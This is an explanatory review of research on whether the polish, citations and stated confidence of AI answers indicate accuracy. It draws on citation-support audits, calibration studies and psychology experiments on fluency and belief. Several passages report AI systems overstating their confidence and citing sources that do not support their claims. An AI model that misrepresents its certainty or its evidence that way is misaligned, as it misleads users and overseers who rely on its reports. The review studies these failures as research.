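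| Search engine, early 2023 | Fluency | Perceived usefulness | Sentences with full support | Citations that support their sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat scored highest for fluency and usefulness and lowest on both measures of support. Across the four systems, perceived usefulness and citation accuracy had a correlation of −0.96. With only four data points, that figure is weak evidence about search engines in general, but the researchers found a plausible reason for it. Systems that copied closely from their sources had more accurate citations and sometimes less relevant answers. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological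 evolution, which were correctly cited but not much use as an answer.

### Citation support in 2025 and 2026

Recent systems are far better at citing sources that exist than at citing sources that support the claims they are cited for.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC (2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model acted as a research agent, a program that searches the web repeatedly and then writes a report with references. The researchers checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific claim. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the cited pages supported between 39% of claims (GPT-5 Mini) and 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, but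 the pages supported only 48% of its claims.

The models passed fewer claim checks when they were allowed more tool calls, such as searches. When the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The share of links that worked and the share of cited pages that were relevant both stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who clicked on a few references and glanced at the pages would have noticed no decline.

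Not every failed claim is false, because a claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. The software also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, which the model's wording may not have implied. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) suggests why relevant pages so often fail to support a claim. It argues that search systems choose pages by similarity of content rather than logical support, and calls the resulting citations "plausibility signals rather than evidential links". A system that chooses pages this way can return an article that refutes the claim, since the two can be very similar in content.

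The same gap appears in medical research. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations that three open-weight models made to real biomedical records. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, the model cited the wrong paper.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach far more people than research agents do. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026) collected Overviews for popular searches in spring 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted 4.1% of all claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers' software could retrieve. Citing more credible websites made little difference to whether claims were supported.

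The result was much worse for health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its cited pages recommended.

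The two studies of Overviews are hard to compare. One used health questions that averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation, while the other used trending searches. The teams also divided and checked the text differently. Most readers would have seen the same tidy format in both cases.

Agnoli and colleagues also used an AI grader to score the Overviews against physicians' criteria for a good answer. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy, and this score was unrelated to how well the citations supported the text. Citation support makes a claim easier to check, but a model can cite the wrong page for a true fact or accurately repeat a page that is wrong.

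#### Why the audits disagree

Other audits report higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Another tested systems on 100 research tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, and the best scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

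Part of the difference comes from how the citations were checked. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) warns that showing the checker only the beginning of a source can make the share of unsupported claims look several times larger, because the evidence may come later. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample of 100 statements, the automatic checker disagreed with human coders on 19, and in 16 of those the humans found support that the checker had missed. Their figure of 56.7% corrects for such mistakes. A figure for citation support therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured, though none of these audits found that readers could safely assume a citation was right.

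Revising a report can also weaken its citations, so a second draft may look better than the first but be less reliable. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) asked research agents to improve their own drafts. OpenAI's agent lost an average of seven supported claims. When another agent, LC ODR, was asked to change only the format, the number of claims stayed about the same or rose slightly, but fewer of them had citations or support.

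### What polish tells a reader

A feature of a text is evidence of accuracy only if it is more common in accurate texts than in inaccurate ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 reports are accurate. A reader who knows nothing else should then put the chance that a given report is accurate at 80%. The table gives the chance that a polished report is accurate under two invented assumptions.

| Share of reports that are polished | Accurate and polished | Inaccurate and polished | Chance that a polished report is accurate |
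|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of accurate, 45% of inaccurate | 720 | 90 | 720/810 ≈ 89% |
| 99% of both | 792 | 198 | 792/990 = 80% |

In the first case, polish is twice as common among accurate reports as among inaccurate ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing polish doubles the reader's odds that the report is accurate, from 4 to 1 (80%) to 8 to 1 (89%). In the second case, polish is equally common in both groups, so the odds stay at 4 to 1.

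Clumsy writing stops being a useful warning in the same way. Under the first assumption, 80 accurate reports and 110 inaccurate ones are unpolished, so an unpolished report has only a 42% chance of being accurate. Under the second, 8 accurate reports and 2 inaccurate ones are unpolished, so the chance is 80% again.

In documents that people write without help, better writing may go with fewer factual errors, since someone who takes care over the wording may also take care over the figures. But language models can easily polish any text, whatever its content. The four search engines in the 2023 test differed by less than 0.2 points in fluency, too little to separate good answers from bad ones, while the share of fully supported sentences ranged from 11% to 69%.

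### Is stated confidence a better signal?

A model's output can also include a confidence percentage, which seems more informative about accuracy than good prose. To be useful, these percentages should be well calibrated on average and higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on 655 medical exam questions, each in three wordings. The models were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, averaging 74.4% and 76.1%. GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps, averaging 64.4% when right and 59.0% when wrong. Google's Gemini averaged 86.5% confidence overall but answered only 59.1% of questions correctly. With most of these models, a doctor would have learned almost nothing from a high confidence score about whether that particular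 answer was right.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, tested four chatbots in early 2025 on trivia questions with two possible answers. Each chatbot answered a set of 22 questions 100 times. ChatGPT-4o predicted it would get about 17 right and got 14. Gemini 1.5 Flash got about 10 right and afterwards estimated 16. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the exception. It got 16 right and afterwards estimated 15.

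The researchers measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The chatbots scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and human participants scored 0.50.

Calibration alone is not enough to identify which answers are wrong. After the quiz, Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated that it had got 13.7 answers right, very close to the actual 13.2. But its AUROC was 0.48, so its confidence in individual answers did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

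Confidence can be more useful on other tasks. When ChatGPT guessed what simple sketches showed, its confidence distinguished correct from incorrect guesses with an AUROC of 0.76. On the same task, Gemini correctly identified an average of fewer than one of the 20 sketches, but afterward estimated that it had identified 14.

Developers have since replaced the models used in these studies, but the problem persists. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its more recent Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Stated confidence can indicate accuracy slightly better than polished prose does if the model's record on similar questions is known, but otherwise it is mostly a matter of style.

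### Error rates of recent models

Tests without web search measure what a model can recall, while tests with search also depend on whether it finds a good page and reports it correctly. Results from the two kinds of test therefore aren't directly comparable, and questions vary greatly in difficulty even within each kind. The table adds figures for two models to the research-task result above. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*. Those for GPT-5.2 come from *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relays OpenAI's results.

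| System | Test | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | No | 70.2% correct |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AA-Omniscience, questions from 42 fields of economic importance | No | 70.8% correct |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ECLeKTic, questions in 12 languages | No | 12.1% incorrect |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI's own measure | No | 10.9% hallucination rate |
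| Best of several research agents | 100 research tasks | Yes | 68% for factual accuracy |

The remaining 29.8% on SimpleQA Verified includes abstentions as well as wrong answers. The benchmark questions also tend to be difficult, so error rates in everyday use may well be lower. But a long report contains many claims, so even a low error rate per claim can leave several mistakes in it.

Newer models are more accurate on their developers' tests. In OpenAI's tests, the hallucination rate fell from 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 10.9% for GPT-5.2, a drop of about a third, and it fell further when GPT-5.2 could browse the web. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records a later claim by OpenAI that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. This relative figure is hard to use because it could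 describe a fall from 40% to 19% or from 4% to 1.9%.

Outsiders cannot always tell how the companies arrive at such numbers. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy said in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that the technical document for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Still, the improvement in accuracy is probably real, and it matters more than any recent improvement in fluency, which had little room to rise after 2023.

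More knowledge does not always reduce a model's false statements, because the model may also abstain less often. Suppose an old model and a new one are each given 100 questions, with these invented results.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Share of attempted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 10 | 30 | 14% |
| New model | 68 | 20 | 12 | 23% |

The new model would answer more questions correctly and rank higher on accuracy, but a larger share of the answers it gave would be wrong. Something similar happened with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th on a companion measure of how often models abstain instead of answering incorrectly. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives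 more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

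## Do people believe statements more when they are easy to read?

People tend to believe a statement slightly more if they have seen it before. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that repetition makes the statement easier to read. But researchers who made statements easier to read without repeating them have found less consistent effects, and other teams failed to replicate two well-known results. These findings therefore do not establish that people trust AI assistants because their prose is smooth.

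### Why ease might be a guide to truth

Processing fluency, or how easy a reader finds something to take in, depends on the reader as well as the text. A tax lawyer may easily read a treaty clause that a client struggles with. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) lists several things that increase fluency, including repetition, familiar structure, rhyme and strong contrast between text and background.

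They argue that ease can be a reasonable guide to truth. People mostly say what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones. For example, the Great Pyramid is now 138.75 metres high, but a false figure could be 123, 124 or almost anything else. Readers will probably see the true figure more often than any single false one, and so find it easier to process.

Suppose 90 of 100 familiar statements are true, and a reader accepts 60% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. (In an earlier experiment, students accepted 58.7% of repeated statements.) The reader accepts 54 true statements and rejects 4 false ones, so 58 of the 100 judgments are right. If only half of the statements were true, 50 judgments would be right.

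This calculation gives less support for trusting ease than it seems to. The reader beats chance only because most of the statements are true, and would get 90 right by accepting them all. Like polish, ease is evidence of truth only if it is more common among true statements than false ones. In an example from one of the paper's reviewers, one possible statement in 1,000 is true, and a third of true statements are easy to process, but only one false statement in 1,000 is. An easy statement then has about a 25% chance of being true, compared with 0.1% for statements overall.

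*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* similarly shows, in a formal model, that believing repeated statements more makes a person's beliefs more accurate if the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. Both arguments are about repeated statements, so they offer little support for trusting a new claim because it is smoothly worded.

People can also learn when to trust ease of reading. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, had students judge obscure trivia in colours that were easy or hard to read, and gave feedback in which readability either matched the supposedly right answers or did not. Over several experiments, participants relied on ease more when it had led them to right answers before. In a 2007 study by Christian Unkelbach, participants practised on statements where the easy-to-read ones were always false, and then judged hard-to-read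 statements true more often, reversing the usual link.

### Clear print

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) extended the idea beyond repetition by varying the colour of text. They tested 229 undergraduates on 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background in either highly visible colours (blue and red) or moderately visible ones (green, yellow and light blue). Participants judged the highly visible statements true more often than chance, and the moderately visible ones at chance level.

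The effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.13 (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015, *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*). This means the gap between the two averages was about an eighth of the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individual scores typically lie from the average. Results from other studies of visual clarity vary a great deal. Silva and colleagues cite one with no significant overall effect and others with effects of 0.51 and 1.65.

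One explanation for this variation is that ease matters most when it is unexpected. If a reader has just struggled through several faint statements, a clear one may feel surprisingly easy to read and therefore true. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) reported evidence for this. Aktepe and Heck tested it again in two online studies in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (2025), varying how many high-contrast or low-contrast statements appeared in a row. In one condition, participants first calibrated their screens' colours.

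Neither the contrast nor an unexpected change in contrast affected the truth judgments. Participants did read the high-contrast statements faster, which suggests that the colours differed in how easy they were to read. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with those of published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought. An effect as small as 0.13 is easy to miss, so the new studies do not rule one out. Even if the effect exists, it is a poor explanation for why someone would believe a well-written report.

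### Concrete wording

Wording is closer to prose style than colour is. Hansen and Wänke reported in 2010 that people believe trivia more when it is worded concretely than when it is worded abstractly. For example, "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River" is more concrete than "The Roe River is a tributary of the Missouri River." The effect size was dz = 0.48, which is the average difference between each person's ratings of the two kinds of statement, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 68% of people rate the concrete versions as truer, compared with 50% if wording has no effect.

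The study had only 46 participants, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.19 to 0.78. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated the study in two experiments, each with about five times as many people. It was a registered report, so the researchers committed to a hypothesis and an analysis before collecting the data. Hansen advised on the materials and checked the translations from German.

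| Experiment | People analysed | Average truth rating, concrete and abstract (1 to 6) | dz | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Wänke, 2010 | 46 | – | 0.48 | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| Henderson and colleagues, on paper | 246 | 3.57, 3.54 | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Henderson and colleagues, online | 220 | 3.66, 3.63 | 0.11 | −0.01 to 0.22 |

A dz of 0.08 would mean that 53% of people rate the concrete versions as truer, and a dz of 0.11 would mean that 54% do. Neither result is clearly different from zero. The results of the paper experiment fitted "no effect" about 3.5 times better than an effect of the original size. The online results favoured "no effect" by only about 2 to 1, which is weak evidence on its own.

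The original effect may have been a fluke, or it may depend on the language or the participants, since the first study used German-speaking students in Switzerland and the replications used English speakers in Britain and the United States. The first study was also an imperfect test of reading ease, because the theory behind it is that a concrete verb such as "wrote" brings to mind a vivid event that seems easy to verify, which is not quite the same as being easy to read.

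### Repetition

The evidence is much stronger for the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of obscure claims, then rate the truth of a second list that mixes some of those claims with new ones.

In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" up to nine times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. A week later, participants in the first experiment rated the truth of repeated statements at 4.49 out of 6 on average, and new ones at 3.76. In both experiments, belief rose most the second time people saw a statement, and by less with each further repetition. All the statements were true, so the higher ratings here were also more accurate.

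Most studies find smaller effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which is often a sign that small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated a Hedges' g of 0.37 (confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). Hedges' g is Cohen's d slightly adjusted for small samples. Repetition increased belief in true and false statements by similar amounts.

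The next table converts several effect sizes into the chance that a randomly chosen rating from the first group is higher than one from the second. With no effect, that chance would be 50%. The percentages assume that ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The figure for concrete wording uses the averages from Henderson and colleagues' two experiments, because dz is not directly comparable with g.

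| Comparison | Effect size | Chance that the first rating is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete and abstract wording | about 0.07 | 52% |
| Repeated and new statements, if people judged truth at the first reading | 0.10 | 53% |
| Repeated and new headlines | 0.17 | 55% |
| Repeated and new statements, all studies | 0.37 | 60% |

A statement's content can affect belief far more than whether the reader has seen it before. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined experiments with 194,438 participants in total and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news, with an effect of 1.12, or a 79% chance on the same scale. But news stories often contain clues to whether they are true, whereas experimenters usually choose trivia that participants know nothing about. An unfamiliar growth rate in a company report is more like the trivia.

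How people first read a statement seems to matter. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.47 in studies where people had first read the statements passively, but only 0.10, not clearly different from zero, where they had first judged whether each statement was true. One explanation is that judging a claim makes people recall what they already know about it. Some experiments suggest that this protection disappears after about two days.

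An assistant can easily repeat a claim in a report's summary, body and conclusion, in slightly different words each time. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of exact repetition and paraphrase, though they had only 16 results for paraphrases. Repetition within a single document can also reduce belief. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment in which a newspaper interview included a claim one, three, five or seven times. The claim was that microcredits had reduced poverty in emerging nations. The analysis suggested that repetition made the claim seem truer, but that readers also saw it as an attempt to persuade them, which reduced their belief.

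### From repeated claims to good prose

Several findings count against the idea that all these effects come from a single feeling of ease, so evidence about repetition may not apply to clear print or good prose.

Silva and colleagues trained people to associate ease of reading with falsehood, as Unkelbach had done. The training worked less well when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour contrast. In a second experiment, people who had learned to distrust clear print still treated repetition as a sign of truth. Unkelbach had found that the effect of training with contrast did carry over to repetition, but his experiment did not vary the two at the same time.

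Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, varied both visual contrast and repetition and asked people to judge either how true statements were or how attractive they looked. They paraphrased the repeated statements so that the meaning was familiar but the wording was not. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" became "Brobdingnag was the second place Gulliver went to in his journeys". Repetition had more influence on judgments of truth, and contrast had more influence on judgments of attractiveness. If the same holds for business documents, a clean layout may make a report more attractive without making its claims much more believable.

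Ease of reading may not be the main reason people believe repeated statements more. According to a rival explanation, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links between a statement's parts in the reader's memory, and people judge truth by how well those parts fit together. Stronger links also make the statement easier to read, so the two explanations are hard to separate. But if the links are the main reason, smoother wording alone would do little to make people believe a statement.

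Other experiments have changed the style of a claim or the name attached to it. In one, people judged the rhyming "Birds of a feather flock together" more likely to be true than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014), in *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, found that claims seemed truer when attributed to someone with an easily pronounced name. These results suggest that irrelevant details can influence belief, but neither experiment tested whether a well-organised page of prose has the same effect.

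Many of the experiments also mixed easy and difficult statements. Hassan and Barber combined repeated and new trivia because variation in ease makes the effect more likely to appear. A language model's report is usually smooth throughout, so readers have few difficult sentences for comparison. In Ye and colleagues' data, the effect was 0.17 when different groups saw the repeated and the new statements, and 0.38 when the same people saw both. However, the first figure comes from only five results, and its confidence interval is too wide to show a real difference.

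Some researchers have proposed that hard-to-read text improves people's accuracy by making them think harder. *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025) describes studies in which people who read questions in awkward fonts were more likely to reconsider their first answer, and got more right. Later research has cast doubt on this explanation, partly because unusual-looking text may help just by attracting attention. There is therefore little reason to make an AI report harder to read in the hope that people will check it.

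A direct test of whether good prose makes claims more believable would give people the same claims in a well-written passage and a badly written one. This is harder than changing the colour of the text, because an editor who improves a passage may also remove a qualification or make a claim more assertive. Readers might also trust the better version for reasons other than ease of reading, such as assuming that a careful writer has checked the figures.

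## How well do readers spot errors in fluent answers?

Readers miss many of the errors in fluent answers, and they miss more when an answer is worded confidently. Longer explanations also raise readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. It is less clear whether fluency itself makes errors harder to spot, because hardly any experiments have varied the quality of the writing while keeping the facts the same.

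Measuring how well readers spot errors requires both the share of false claims they flag and the share of true claims they flag by mistake. Suppose 20 of the 100 claims in a report are false, and a reader flags 12 of the false ones. If the reader also flags 8 of the 80 true claims, the flags are informative, because they fall on 60% of the false claims and only 10% of the true ones. If the reader instead flags 48 of the true claims, the flags fall on 60% of both kinds and are no better than chance. Few experiments report both figures. Many ask people only which answer they prefer or how much they trust an answer, without asking them to look for errors.

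### Bad grammar and wrong facts

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, varied language mistakes and factual errors separately. They used GPT-4 to answer 40 general questions that need no specialist knowledge. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had sound content but spelling or grammar mistakes typical of an English learner. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not made the mistakes they asked for.

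One question was how best to deal with stress. An answer with major factual errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Another answer gave ordinary advice about exercise and sleep but was ungrammatical, beginning "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly".

A total of 377 crowd workers compared the answers in pairs and either picked the better one or called a tie. Twenty people whom the researchers call experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. They held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they were not specialists in the topics. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. The gap between two ratings predicts the result of a match:

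expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a tie as ½. The next table applies this formula to the published ratings to give the expected score of a correct 100-word answer against each flawed version. A score of 50% would mean that raters had no preference.

| Flaw in the other answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
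| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% |
| Grammar mistakes | 61% | 58% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% |

The experts strongly preferred the correct answer to one with several major errors, but the crowd workers preferred it only slightly. The crowd workers marked answers down about as much for bad grammar as for major factual errors, and more for being short than for either. A single minor error, such as an invented name or a wrong number, made little difference to either group.

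These results need some caution because GPT-4 wrote each version separately, so the ungrammatical answers also gave somewhat different advice from the correct ones. The raters' task was also to choose the better answer, not to look for errors. Some crowd workers may have barely read the answers, although the site made them wait 20 seconds before responding. Their agreement with experts was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Wu and Aji then asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, but this did not significantly improve the crowd's judgments.

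#### Adding polish to readable text

Assistants rarely write as clumsily as the learners in that experiment, so a more practical question is whether people trust readable text more after an AI model has polished it. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this, using the abstracts of 150 machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT's release. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rewrite each abstract and also write a new one from the paper's full text. Sixty-nine readers who knew the field then rated a selection of the original, rewritten and new abstracts.

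About half of the readers did not know who or what had written each abstract. On a scale from −2 to 2, their trust averaged an estimated 0.38 for the human abstracts and 0.28 for the AI-edited ones, so there was no sign that AI editing increased trust. Readers who knew the origin of each abstract trusted both kinds more, with averages of 0.78 for the human abstracts and 0.83 for the AI-edited ones. When they saw all three versions of an abstract side by side, they strongly preferred the AI-edited one.

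Trust in these summaries may therefore depend more on what readers know about the author than on small improvements in the prose. But the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of editing, and the model may have changed the content as well as the style. The readers rated the abstracts without checking them against the papers, so the study does not measure how many errors they would have caught.

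A stronger test would plant the same error in a plain explanation and a highly fluent one. *Eclipsing Expertise*, a conference paper by Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026), describes such a design but reports no results. Experts use an AI system that supports their decisions, and separate groups see explanations that differ in fluency but contain the same analysis, including one deliberate logical error.

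### Assertive answers

The evidence about assertiveness is better. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied 1,500 outputs from five models of that time, including Llama 2 13B and Falcon 40B. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered "how to" questions. For some outputs, the model had one of four hidden instructions about style: to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use words suitable for a child.

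Crowd workers marked which kinds of error each output contained. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each kind themselves, because changing the style might change the true number of errors. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones.

Crowd workers reported factual errors more often in the cautious answers than in answers with no style instruction, while the researchers found errors less often. The researchers noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowd workers seem to have taken an uncertain tone as a sign of inaccuracy.

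Complexity did not have the same effect. The crowd reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, although the researchers found fewer in the complex answers. Hosking and colleagues could not study fluency because less than 1% of the outputs in an earlier part of their work contained fluency errors.

The researchers' own checks are a useful standard but not a neutral one, because the researchers knew what they expected to find. Assertiveness and complexity were hard to separate, because raters tended to see simple answers as less assertive. The cautious instruction raised the models' refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the main comparison leaves refusals out. Including them did not significantly change the conclusions.

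In the earlier part of the work, which covered 900 outputs, some raters saw an answer to the wrong request. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, so they should have marked the answer as irrelevant but no less factual. Instead, they marked it as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters quickly form a general impression of an answer, which then influences their other judgments. A good impression could also make raters miss errors, but this comparison only tested a bad one.

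Readers do not always prefer the more certain text. For *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025) showed 99 American adults pairs of articles that corrected false claims about COVID-19. A professional fact-checker wrote one article in each pair, and GPT-4, Llama 2 or Mistral wrote the other. The participants did not know that AI was involved, and the two kinds of article were about the same length.

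Software analysis of the full collection found that the AI articles expressed less certainty and used less evidence. Even so, about 62% of participants preferred them for clarity, completeness and persuasiveness, often mentioning their focus, neutral tone and professional appearance. Assertiveness is therefore only one thing that can make a text persuasive. The study measured preferences and did not test whether these readers would have noticed a false statement in the article they liked.

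### Long explanations and the calibration gap

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. The model's confidence came from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users do not normally see. The participants, 301 Americans recruited online, saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

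The researchers used two measures. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence, then averages the difference between the confidence and the share that were right. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of ten answers, of which six are right, and 60% sure of another ten, of which five are right. The differences are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 20 points. AUROC, as before, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

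- The reader is 30 points too confident about the first ten and 10 points too confident about the others, so the calibration error is 20 points.
- There are 99 ways to pair one of the 11 right answers with one of the 9 wrong ones. The reader has more confidence in the right answer in 30 pairs and equal confidence in 49. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is (30 + 24.5) / 99, or 0.55.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations.

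| Model and questions | Answers that were right | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers were slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the models' own probabilities separated them much more reliably. The readers' calibration error was also much larger than the models', a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the calibration gap. On the multiple-choice questions, the gap arose mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

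Participants had few ways to check the answers, since most lacked specialist knowledge and the researchers told them not to look up answers to the trivia questions. The researchers also chose questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so wrong answers were more common than in a typical set. A reader used to an assistant that is usually right could easily overestimate the accuracy of these answers.

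A second experiment, with 179 participants, varied the assertiveness and length of the explanations. They began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and readers were more confident when the wording was more certain. Each level of certainty came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The typical long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the typical short one had between 24 and 34.

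Readers were most confident after a long explanation, less confident after a short one, and least confident with none. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured "no difference" by about 4 to 1.

Preferring longer answers is sometimes reasonable. A 100-word answer about stress can contain more useful advice than a 50-word one, which may be why Wu and Aji's raters preferred it. But readers go wrong when they treat length as evidence of accuracy. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators judged AI answers over three rounds and tended to reward density and the number of references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also missed some factual errors. The study did not vary length on its own, so its observations support the experiment by Steyvers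 and colleagues but add little to it.

#### Wording that matches the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if an assistant said "I am not sure" only when its confidence was low. They reanalyzed their second experiment, keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, both the calibration error and the AUROC of readers' confidence were closer to the model's.

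However, the participants' own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose an answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Readers can learn from a model's honest expression of doubt that an answer needs checking, but those who don't know the subject still need another source to find the right one.

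### When the source is in view

Readers who can compare an AI version with the original document should find changes easier to notice. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested this with 306 people, nearly all native speakers of English. The participants used a website that appeared to translate English into Chinese and back, but the researchers had prepared all the texts in advance.

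The researchers varied readability and faithfulness together. ChatGPT first paraphrased each original to make it easy to read. A researcher then restored some of the lost content to make a more faithful version that was still readable. Half of the originals were simple stories, and half were passages from a nineteenth-century translation of the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, with sentences averaging 72 words. Each participant saw the originals beside the final English and rated the translation quality from 1 to 7.

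| Original | Version | Overlap in content words | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple story | Easy to read | 38% | 5.27 |
| Simple story | More faithful | 71% | 5.85 |
| Philosophical prose | Easy to read | 14% | 5.21 |
| Philosophical prose | More faithful | 45% | 5.23 |

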